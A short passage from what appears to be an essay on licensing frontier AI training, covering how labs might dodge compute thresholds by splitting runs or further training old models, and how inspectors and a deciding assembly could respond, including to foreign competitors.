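A lab might also try to avoid the gates by splitting one large run into several small ones, or by training an old model further. The law would therefore have to count all the computing power that went into a model, and inspectors would need access to the lab's records. Foreign competitors would be harder to deal with. If a lab abroad was about to train a similar model, the assembly would have to decide whether that justified going ahead, and it would need evidence about the competitor from someone other than the lab asking for permission.
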